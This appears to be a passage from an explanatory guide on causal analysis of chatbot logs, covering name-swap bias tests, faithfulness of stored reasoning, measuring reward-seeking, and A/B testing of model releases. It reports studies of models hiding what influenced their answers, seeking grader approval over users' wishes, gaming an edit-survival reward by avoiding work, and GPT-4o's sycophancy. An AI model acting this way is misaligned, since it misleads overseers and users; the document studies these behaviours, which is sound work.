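A second maze tests memory. A cue at the start shows which way to turn at the end. One agent has an internal memory and the other has none, yet both nearly always reach the reward. Halfway along, the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time, while the agent without memory succeeded in 10.7% of runs with one cue and 0.4% with the other. The agent without memory had been staying near the wall on the correct side, so its position recorded which cue it had seen.

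In another test, two agents step left or right at the same moment, and one of them imitates the other. Watching them gives no evidence about which one leads, so the researchers forced the red agent to step left. If the blue agent went right anyway, the probability that blue was the leader rose from 50% to 82%. If blue also went left, that probability fell to 36%.

The maze had so few features that the floor was easy to suspect. Déletang and colleagues say the main difficulty in practice is coming up with the right hypotheses and experiments. A logged conversation may contain thousands of words, any of which could matter. Observational studies help by suggesting which features to edit.

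### Swapping the name on real requests

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) varied the user's name in the context of real ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from an earlier chat, so the OpenAI researchers could generate replies to the same request as if it came from Mary or from John. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

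A language model compared the replies and judged whether the pair reinforced a harmful gender stereotype, for example by advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. Some pairs will fit a stereotype by chance and some will reverse it by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped pairs. If 60 of 10,000 pairs fit a stereotype and 52 reversed it, the net rate would be 0.08%.

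The rates were below 0.1% for random English prompts. When the prompts were sorted by task, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2% on requests for a story. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The grader agreed closely with human raters on gender but less well on race, so the results for race are less certain.

A low rate means the name itself has little effect on average. Women and men may still receive different replies because they ask about different things or write differently, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a name swap doesn't capture this. A log could therefore show a large difference between groups even though swapping the name changes almost nothing.

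OpenAI still runs a version of this test on new models. Its system card for GPT-5.5 describes more than 600 prompts chosen because GPT-4o-mini often gave biased responses to them, and reports that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as GPT-5.1. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten. The factor of ten may be wrong for newer models, since the prompts were selected for GPT-4o-mini's failures.

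In the newest comparable study, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) varied details about patients instead of users. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, six invented cases of acute pain and 50 written by clinicians. They varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by implying them with a name, and compared each patient with a White man. Both versions of a case used the same random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws.

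None of the 1,386 comparisons across these configurations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For pain ratings, the results ruled out differences larger than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker because an earlier part of the study, with four models, couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

The configurations differed far more from each other. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. Some of that range may come from the serving software and the prompt format, which also varied. A hospital that switched models could therefore see a large change in recommendations even if its patients stayed the same.

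### Edits that change more than one thing

Changing a patient from male to female in a question also changes several words, and a model may react to the new wording instead of the gender. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they only reworded a sentence.

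Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text, as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. When they did this on a medical dataset in which an earlier analysis had found models sensitive to gender and writing style, only five of 120 tests were significant. At an uncorrected threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce about six.

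Equal rates of change don't prove that two edits have the same effect, because the changes may go in different directions. Suppose rewording changes the treatment of 140 out of 1,000 patients, with 70 gaining a painkiller and 70 losing one. If a gender swap also changes 140 decisions but all 140 patients lose the painkiller, the model is biased. Yang and colleagues also tested for direction and found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

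Counting changed answers can also miss an effect that is too small to reverse a decision. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues found that comparing the probabilities themselves was a much more powerful test. Outside researchers may not have access to these probabilities, in which case they have to sample many responses.

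Tests of chatbots that remember facts about their users also need a control. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) adds one line before a question, such as "I am a woman", and compares the effect with adding a blank space or the word "Okay". The simplest control is to run the unchanged prompt again. Young and Matthews cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical agent took a different action in 8.7% of identical repeats, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned caution with controlled substances. If a name swap changed 15% of these controlled-substance decisions, the name might have had no effect, because repeating the same prompt changes more of them than that.

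Names also differ in several ways at once. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose which of two names best completed a sentence. The order of the names influenced the choice most, followed by gender, age, popularity and race. Using several names for each group averages out the quirks of individual names, but it doesn't remove the effect of popularity if all the names for one group are less common than those for the other.

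Other ways of indicating a group also have side effects. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and found that the apparent bias depended on which cue was used. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models favoured the indicated person less on balance when a name suggested the person's group than when the prompt stated it. This may be because models have learned to respond carefully to explicit labels. To explain behaviour in a real log, an analyst should therefore edit the cue that the log contains.

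### Unnatural contexts and interacting features

An edit can also create a context that would never occur in real use. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) begins its prompts with a sentence that gives the user's age, gender and nationality and calls the user a professional. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. The measured effect is real for these prompts, but it may not apply to a user who reveals their age only by mentioning retirement. Changing the stored name in ChatGPT is a more natural edit, since any name could have been there.

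An odd context may also make a model suspect that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports that in replayed conversations the model seldom reasoned about how it would be graded, but it did so much more often in some artificial evaluations, particularly impossible coding tasks. If an edit makes a conversation look artificial, the analyst may mistake the model's response to a suspected test for an effect of the edited feature. A placebo edit controls for this only if it makes the conversation look equally artificial.

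The effect of even a natural edit may depend on the rest of the context. Eloundou and colleagues describe a request to ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Changing the user's name affected which kind of project ChatGPT suggested, but when the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the mix of suggestions was the same for both names. An analyst who had tested only one wording would have been wrong about the other.

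Statisticians call this an interaction. For two features, x and y, each either present (1) or absent (0), its size is:

interaction = [p(1,1) − p(0,1)] − [p(1,0) − p(0,0)]

The first bracket is the effect of x when y is present, and the second is its effect when y is absent. Estimating the interaction requires all four combinations of x and y. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* crosses two ages, two genders and two nationalities, which gives eight versions of each prompt. Ten features with two values each would need 1,024 versions, so analysts have to decide in advance which interactions are plausible.

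Interactions between features can also hide a cause. Suppose a chatbot gives short answers if its system prompt contains an instruction to be brief or its memory includes a note that the user likes short answers. When both are present, removing either one changes nothing, so an analyst who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both would reveal the mistake, because the answers would get longer.

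### Whether the logged reasoning is the reason

Some logs store the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Reading this reasoning is much easier than testing hundreds of edits to the context, but it may not show what caused the answer. Researchers check this by adding a hint that they know influences the answer and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this experiment on 12 openly available reasoning models:

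1. Each model answers 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint.
2. It answers them again with a hint that points to one option. There are six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern, and information that the model supposedly obtained without permission.
3. For the cases in which the hint changed the answer, graders check whether the reasoning acknowledges its influence.

The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, whose design Young followed, found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The share also varied with the type of hint. It was 53.9% for hints based on a user's opinion, so a study of sycophancy that relied on the reasoning would miss the user's influence in almost half of the cases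 where it changed the answer.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the content of the hint, as happened with the paraphrased medical questions. In those cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would be accurate, but the test would count it as unfaithful. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint would show how common such changes are.

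Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress it in their final answers. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. A keyword can also show only that the model noticed the hint, not that it relied on it. Whatever the reason for the gap, a log that stores only final answers contains much less evidence about such influences.

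More recent models have the same problem. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5's reasoning reveals the influence of a patient's own guess at the diagnosis. In some cases the reasoning treated the guess warily, mentioned that it might be a trap, and didn't cite it as evidence. A second model that read this reasoning judged that the guess hadn't been used. Yet across many cases the guess made GPT-5.5 more likely to choose the patient's diagnosis, and OpenAI concluded that the model's reasoning had become less faithful in this test. The influence could be detected only by comparing many responses.

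Readers of the reasoning can also make the opposite mistake. In another of OpenAI's medical tests, the second model sometimes reported that GPT-5.5 had used a piece of evidence when GPT-5.5 had only considered the answer it supported and then chosen a different answer.

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer even when it doesn't reliably show what else influenced that answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by planting a sentence in the model's reasoning, such as a claim that the model should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. As the title indicates, the planted reasons influenced the responses, but the models didn't disclose them. Asking a chatbot afterwards why it left something out is therefore a poor substitute for reading the stored reasoning.

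The stored reasoning is best treated as a source of hypotheses. If a coding agent writes that it deleted a test because the test was outdated, an analyst can edit the file to make the test clearly current and rerun the step several times. If the agent deletes the test just as often, the stated reason probably wasn't the cause.

### Separating the grader's wishes from the user's

Explanations of what a model is trying to achieve are harder to test because different aims often lead to the same action. Training reinforces the responses that a grader scores highly. A model might learn from this to help the user, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what users want, the two kinds of model behave alike, just as agents A and B did while the floor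 matched the reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. An ordinary context edit would put this information in the prompt. That can work. When the researchers asked one model for a random odd number, in a prompt with a stray block of metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers, it answered 4. But models may not believe claims in their context, so a model that answered 5 might be indifferent to the grader or might not believe the metadata.

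The researchers instead continued training the model on invented articles and textbooks that present a particular claim about the grader as true. This changes the model itself, so it isn't strictly a context edit. To compensate, they trained two copies of the same model on matched sets of documents that make opposite claims, then compared the copies.

Giving the model one belief about the grader would not be enough to show that it seeks reward. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a shorter form called a list comprehension. Suppose the documents state that the grader rewards comprehensions, and the model begins to write more of them. It may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users also like comprehensions and be trying to please them. It may also write more of them because the documents made comprehensions more prominent.

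Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the user, or another authority, the opposite preference. In one copy, the grader wants comprehensions and the user wants loops. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions:

grader gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, user wants loops) − rate(grader wants loops, user wants comprehensions)

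Some invented rates show how this separates the explanations:

| What the model does | Grader wants comprehensions, user wants loops | Grader wants loops, user wants comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| Follows the user | 20% | 90% | −70 points |
| Follows its own habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

If the models in the first two rows had held only a belief about the grader, both could have written more comprehensions. Giving the two parties opposing preferences makes the models do opposite things. Any effect of a style's prominence in the documents should also cancel out, because both sets of documents discuss both styles.

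The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a capabilities-focused training run. The grader gap generally grew from the early to the late versions. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the corresponding gap stayed small. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, not to authorities in general.

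They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. The model's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's. Such a model could look reliably honest in a log from a period when the grader rewarded honesty.

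To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues used models whose tendencies they already knew. Training one openly available model to exploit flaws in its grader raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. They also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly showed which party each model favoured.

The gap could still depend on how well the extra training worked. If the late version of o3 learned more readily from documents about graders than from documents about users, its gap might grow even if its aims had not changed. The results also don't show how strongly the released o3 seeks reward, because the researchers tested versions from before safety training. And the measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. Telling these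 aims apart would require another situation where they lead to different actions.

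## How a live A/B test isolates the effect of a policy change

A live A/B test shows how people react to a model's responses and where the conversation goes afterwards. Context edits and replays can't show this because they mostly stop at the next response. Suppose a chatbot developer wants to know whether a new version of its model will refuse more users. The developer randomly assigns some users to the old version and others to the new one, lets both groups use the product as usual, and compares the share of users in each group who were refused at least once.

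### Choosing what to assign

The operator could randomise users, conversations or single messages. Randomising messages gives the most data, but one conversation would then contain replies from both versions, each responding to context the other had helped to create, so the test would miss most of the effects that build up over several turns. Randomising conversations keeps each conversation on one version, although stored memory and the user's habits still carry over to the next. Randomising users keeps each user on one version for the whole test but leaves fewer independent units.

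Conversations that mix turns from different models are also unusual input for a model. According to *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, 2026), when someone switches models in the middle of a chat in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the second model receives a history that another model produced. That history includes calls to tools the second model may not have, so Cursor adds instructions to steer it away from them. A test that switched models at random from turn to turn would partly measure how well each model takes over from the other.

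Some tests need a larger unit of assignment. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, mention business customers whose rules don't allow people in the same organisation to have different versions. The operator then has to assign each whole organisation to one version.

Analysts should count every user in the group the operator assigned them to, even users who later switch to another model. Those who switch may be the ones the model refused most often, and leaving them out would then make the new version look better than it is.

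### Running both versions at the same time

A company can also release the new version to everyone and compare the weeks before and after. In the earlier example of March and April, refusals rose from 2% to 2.95% because users' questions changed, even though the new policy was more lenient. A company relying on this comparison would wrongly attribute the rise to the new policy.

If the developer had run both policies in April on randomly assigned groups of users, the groups would have asked the same kinds of questions, apart from chance differences. The old policy would have refused 4% of requests and the new one 2.95%. The difference, −1.05 points, equals the policy's contribution in the earlier split. News events, holidays, logging errors and changes to shared software would also affect both groups, so their direct effects would cancel.

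The result still depends on when the test runs. The same policy change would have lowered the refusal rate by only 0.35 points with March's questions, because fewer people were asking about drug doses then.

### How many users the test needs

An operator has to decide in advance how small an effect the test should be able to detect. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a common rule for the number of units in each group:

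n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measure and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The rule assumes a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, meaning the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ.

The number 16 comes from the variance of the difference between two averages, 2σ²/n. A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to pass that threshold, the true effect δ must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting δ² equal to 2.8² × 2σ²/n gives n ≈ 15.7σ²/δ², which rounds to 16σ²/δ².

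For a yes-or-no measure with rate p, the variance σ² is p(1 − p). If 10% of users get a refusal and the developer wants to detect a change of one percentage point, each group needs 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² = 14,400 users. Detecting a change of half a point would take four times as many.

Measuring changes in rare behaviours takes far larger samples. Suppose a model lies about a tool result in 10 of every 100,000 turns, and the developer wants to detect a doubling of that rate. The rule gives 160,000 turns per group using the variance at the old rate, and 240,000 using the average of the variances at the old and doubled rates, so about 200,000 is a reasonable target. If the rate did double, there would be around 20 cases in the group with the old policy and 40 in the group with the new one. Detecting a 10% increase would take around 16 million turns per group.

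Some products have enough traffic for this. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. But the calculation assumes that turns are independent, and many of these requests come from the same people.

Small tests are also misleading when they find a significant effect. An earlier study reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised the click rate by 55%, based on 919 visits. With so few visits and a click rate of about 7%, only an increase of around 45% or more could reach significance. If the true effect were a 1% increase, any significant increase would therefore overstate it by a factor of about 45 or more. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with 1.9 to 2.8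 million users each and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant.

### Checking the group sizes

Before looking at the results, analysts check whether the groups have the planned sizes. A deviation too large to be due to chance is a sample ratio mismatch, which *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) describes as one of the most useful signs of problems with the data.

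Suppose the operator assigns 100,000 users evenly, but the new version crashes for 1,000 people before the software writes a log entry. The log then contains 50,000 users in one group and 49,000 in the other. The smaller group is 500 short of half the total. The standard deviation of its size is √99,000 / 2, or about 157, so the shortfall is more than three standard deviations and very unlikely to be chance. If all 1,000 missing users would have met a refusal, the new version's refusal rate would appear to be 8.2% instead of 10%. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the crashes would keep removing the same kind of user.

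Such mismatches are fairly common. Microsoft found them in about 6% of its A/B tests. At LinkedIn, they used to affect about 10% of the tests that analysed only users who met some condition. If the version users receive influences whether they meet the condition, the two selected groups are no longer comparable, even though the original assignment was random.

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues report that the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, tested a donation box with rounded corners and measured a 15% drop. Staff found this implausible and asked an outside statistician, who noticed from the software's output that the groups were unbalanced. Because of a bug, the new box's share of the data had varied between 50% and 100% during the test. The two groups therefore came partly from different days, so the test had the same weakness as a before-and-after comparison.

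A comparison can be biased even when the groups are equal in size. If crashes removed 1,000 experts from one group and 1,000 beginners from the other, the sizes would match even though the groups now had different mixes of skill.

### Estimating the difference

In the invented test, suppose that 1,440 of 14,400 users (10.0%) met a refusal with the old version and 1,613 of 14,400 (11.2%) with the new one. The standard error of the difference is:

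√(0.100 × 0.900 / 14,400 + 0.112 × 0.888 / 14,400) ≈ 0.0036

The estimated effect is 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.9. The developer can be fairly confident that the new version increases refusals, but cannot tell whether the increase is closer to half a point or two points.

People often misread the p-value of such a result. It is the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions had the same effect. It isn't the probability that the finding is false, which also depends on how often the tested changes work. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, calculate this second probability as:

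P(no effect | significant) = απ / [απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)]

Here π is the share of tested changes that have no effect, 1 − β is the power, and α is the chance that an ineffective change produces a significant improvement (2.5% for a two-sided test at the 5% level). If one change in ten works and the power is 80%, about 22% of the significant improvements are false positives.

Low power makes a positive result much more likely to be false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer discuss a published test in which a new web page seemed to increase sign-ups or purchases by 337%, based on only 157 visitors across the two versions. They estimate that the test had about 3% power and that, even if a third of such changes work, the finding had a 63% chance of being false.

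An automated grader causes fewer problems in an A/B test than when estimating a rate from one log. If the grader has the same sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ for both versions, its false alarms cancel and:

measured difference = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true difference

A grader that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others would shrink the measured difference between the two arms by 11%, if its error rates were the same in both. False alarms also add noise when the behaviour is rare. The error rates may differ between the arms, since a new model may phrase its refusals in ways the grader is more likely to miss.

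### Why repeated turns count for less

A test with 100,000 turns from 5,000 users contains much less information than one with a single turn from each of 100,000 users. Someone who writes crime fiction may get refusals repeatedly, while someone who asks for recipes gets none, so the twentieth turn from either user adds little to what the first nineteen showed.

Deng, Knoblich and Lu give a formula for the simple case in which each user contributes m turns. The variance of the average is larger than for independent turns by a factor of:

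1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between users. With 20 turns per user and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the 100,000 turns give about as much information as 21,000 independent turns. An analyst who treated them as independent would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be. For the rare behaviour above, even ρ = 0.05 would raise the required number of turns per group from 200,000 to about 390,000.

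Real users differ in how much they write, so analysts use a more general calculation known as the delta method. It starts with two numbers for each user, the count of refusals S and the count of turns N. The overall rate R is the sum of all S divided by the sum of all N. The variance of R is then approximately:

Σ(S − R × N)² / (ΣN)²

The top line adds up one squared deviation per user, so a person with many refusals counts as one large deviation instead of many independent ones. Economists usually calculate margins of error with the cluster-robust variance estimator, and *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (2021) shows that it gives the same answer as the Delta method.

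### Reducing noise with data from before the test

Much of the variation between users existed before the test began. Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced a method called CUPED that removes part of it. For each user, the analyst takes the measure from the test period, Y, and the same measure from an earlier period, X, and calculates:

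adjusted Y = Y − θ × (X − average X)

The best value of θ is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X.

Suppose users of the new version averaged 2.3 refusals during the test and users of the old version averaged 2.0. In the month before, when everyone had the old version, the same groups averaged 2.7 and 2.5, so the first group happened to include people who meet more refusals anyway. With θ = 0.8, the adjustment subtracts 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 from the difference of 0.3 and leaves 0.14.

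Adjusting for what happened before the test doesn't bias the result, because the new version can't have influenced it. An analyst who adjusted for the length of conversations during the test could bias the result, since the new version may cause some of the refusals by changing that length.

If the two periods have a correlation of r, the variance falls by a fraction r², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. Deng, Xu and colleagues report a reduction of about 50% on Bing, which let them run a test with half the users or in half the time. The method can't help with new users, who have no earlier data.

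### First turns and later turns

The difference between the groups is the total effect of the swap. It includes both what the new version does in a given context and the effect of later contexts that the new version helped create. A company needs the total effect to decide whether to release the model, but a researcher has to separate the two parts to explain the behaviour.

The analysis starts with the first turn of each user's first conversation after the test begins. Neither version has replied yet, so both groups have the same mix of contexts apart from chance. The shares w(k) in the behaviour-rate identity are therefore equal, and the whole difference between the groups comes from p(k).

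On later turns the contexts differ as well. Suppose that an invented chatbot is sycophantic in 4% of first turns with the old version and 5% with the new one. By the fifth turn, the rates are 8% and 14%. The gap has grown from one point to six, but the new version may simply respond differently to long conversations, whoever wrote the earlier replies. Replaying each group's fifth-turn contexts with the other model would help to settle this:

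| Source of the fifth-turn contexts | Old model responds | New model responds |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's conversations | 8% | 10% |
| New version's conversations | 11% | 14% |

The 8% and the 14% come from the live test, and the other two numbers come from replay. On the old version's conversations, the new model's rate of sycophancy is two points higher than the old model's, and the remaining four points of the gap come from the different contexts. On the new version's conversations, the change of model and the change of contexts account for three points each. The exact shares depend on which conversations the calculation starts from, but in both cases at least half of the gap on the fifth turn comes from contexts that the new version brought about.

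Later turns in a live test are hard to compare directly because the version also affects which conversations continue. Suppose both versions refuse 2% of easy follow-up requests and 20% of hard ones. The old version's users send 200 of each and receive 44 refusals, or 11%. The new version answers more of the easy questions in its first reply, so its users send only 50 easy follow-ups and 200 hard ones, and receive 41 refusals, or 16.4%. The refusal rate per follow-up rises even though users receive fewer refusals. Dividing each version's total refusals by the number of users assigned to it avoids this mistake.

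An operator could also start everyone on the old version and randomly switch half of the users to the new one just before the fifth reply. The two groups' contexts would then be the same on average up to that point. But the new version would be continuing a conversation that the old version started, as it does in a replay.

### Testing the model and the system prompt together

Companies often change the model and the system prompt in the same release. A test of the old combination against the new one gives the effect of the whole package, but not of either part. A two-by-two test assigns users at random to all four combinations. In this invented example, the numbers are the shares of users who meet a refusal:

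| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| New model | 10.5% | 16.0% |

With the old prompt, the new model raises the rate from 10.0% to 10.5%. With the old model, the new prompt raises it from 10.0% to 11.0%. If these effects added up, using both would give a rate of 11.5%. The actual rate is 16.0%, so the interaction is (16.0 − 10.5) − (11.0 − 10.0) = 4.5 percentage points. Perhaps the new prompt contains a vague warning about medical advice that the old model mostly ignored and the new one follows strictly. Neither the new model nor the new prompt alone explains the increase.

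Two separate tests against the current product would have missed this, because neither includes the new model with the new prompt. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which often tests training changes separately and then combines them into one model, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, OpenAI's early assessment was that several of the changes had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the problem when combined.

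Models and harnesses probably interact in coding agents too. Heule and Katz report that OpenAI's models learned to edit files with patches, while Anthropic's learned to replace pieces of text. Both companies' models can use either tool, but they make more mistakes and use more reasoning tokens with the unfamiliar one. Cursor therefore gives each model its own tools and prompts. A test that put both companies' models in the same harness would partly measure which model the harness suited.

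Estimating an interaction takes more users than estimating a single effect because the estimate combines the noise of four groups. With a base rate of 10%, detecting an interaction of one percentage point would take about 28,800 users in each of the four groups. That is four times the total for the simple test, which has two groups of 14,400.

### Effects that differ between groups of users

An average effect can hide large differences between users. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain, 2025) describes a Cursor test in which both groups used the same model. One group's agent could search code by meaning, while the other had only tools that match exact text, so the difference in results came from the harness. With the new search tool, the agent's code was 0.3% more likely to remain in the project overall, and 2.6% more likely in projects with at least 1,000 files. Without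 the tool, dissatisfied follow-up requests were 2.2% more common.

Heule, Jia and Jain explain the small overall effect by noting that not every request requires a search. This is plausible, and so is a larger benefit in big projects, where it is harder to guess the exact words in the right file. But they give no sample sizes or intervals in the post, and they don't say whether Cursor chose the threshold of 1,000 files before seeing the results.

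An analyst who looks at enough groups will nearly always find a significant result by chance. With 20 independent groups and no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 lowers that chance to about 5%, but also makes real effects harder to detect. It is better to name a few groups before the test and treat any other finding as a hypothesis for a new test with different users.

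To find out whether a change affects two groups differently, analysts need to test the difference between the two effects. Suppose the new version raises the refusal rate by 2.2 percentage points among students and 1.0 point among other users, each with a standard error of 1.0. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 1.2 points with a standard error of 1.4, which could easily be due to chance.

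Groups should depend only on traits that users had before the test. "People with long conversations" is a poor choice because the new version may change how long conversations last, and therefore who belongs to the group.

### Testing a model trained on live responses

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains its own coding model, Composer, in a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects users' interactions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards, and updates the model. It then runs the new version on a set of benchmarks and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

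The post reports an A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5 with these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit remains in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the desired direction, which is useful because any one of them could mislead. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (2026), Jain says that the company looks for consistent movement across several measures instead of optimising one. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give no sample sizes or intervals for this test, so the precision of the estimates is unclear. Users may also have complained less partly because they waited less, and the total effect doesn't separate the effect of speed from that of code quality.

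The share of edits that remain in the code has another weakness, because it depends on which edits the model attempts. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A model that does this could raise the share of surviving edits while doing less work. Cursor noticed a sharp fall in the rate of editing and changed the reward. In its post, Cursor doesn't say that this happened in the version it tested, but the example is a good reason to report the number of edits per assigned user alongside the share that survives.

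Frequent updates also make it harder to define what the test compares. If a new version were released every five hours, a group that received each one in turn would use more than 30 versions in a week, and the result would be an average over all of them. To attribute a behaviour to a particular update, the operator would have to keep one version unchanged throughout the test.

Cursor also tests changes to its harness this way. It measures what share of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals, and it uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied, with moving on to the next feature a sign of satisfaction and pasting in an error message a sign of dissatisfaction. Heule and Katz report that in one test, a more expensive model for summarising long contexts made a negligible difference to the agent's quality, and Cursor dropped the idea. A result like this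 can also rule out an explanation. If users had complained that the agent was getting worse in long sessions, a narrow confidence interval around zero would be evidence that a stronger summariser wouldn't fix the problem.

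## What live tests can get wrong about a policy

Random assignment makes two groups of users comparable, but a developer still has to decide what to measure, how long to measure it, and how to act on the result. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT after a favourable A/B test and withdrew it within days because the new version flattered its users.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources. For this update it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its review of the incident, OpenAI explains that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can also favour agreeable responses. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal,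 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, had experienced staff talk to it, and ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The results on the fixed questions generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the staff said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over these impressions.

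The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began returning to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Logs from that week contain responses from the previous model, the new model, the new model with a changed system prompt, and an earlier model. An analyst who didn't know when these changes happened could easily attribute an effect of the prompt to the model.

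*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose this version. Engineers had built many candidates, and the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety went into the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred responses from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users excessively. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. This discussion is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag the problem, unless it happened outside the formal tests.

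### Liking a model and being well served by it

The A/B test probably measured correctly whether users liked HH. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. The complaints after the release don't contradict the result, since they came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not be typical. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) raises the possibility that the new version was a better assistant for most requests and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI's mistake was to treat evidence that people liked the model as enough reason to release it.

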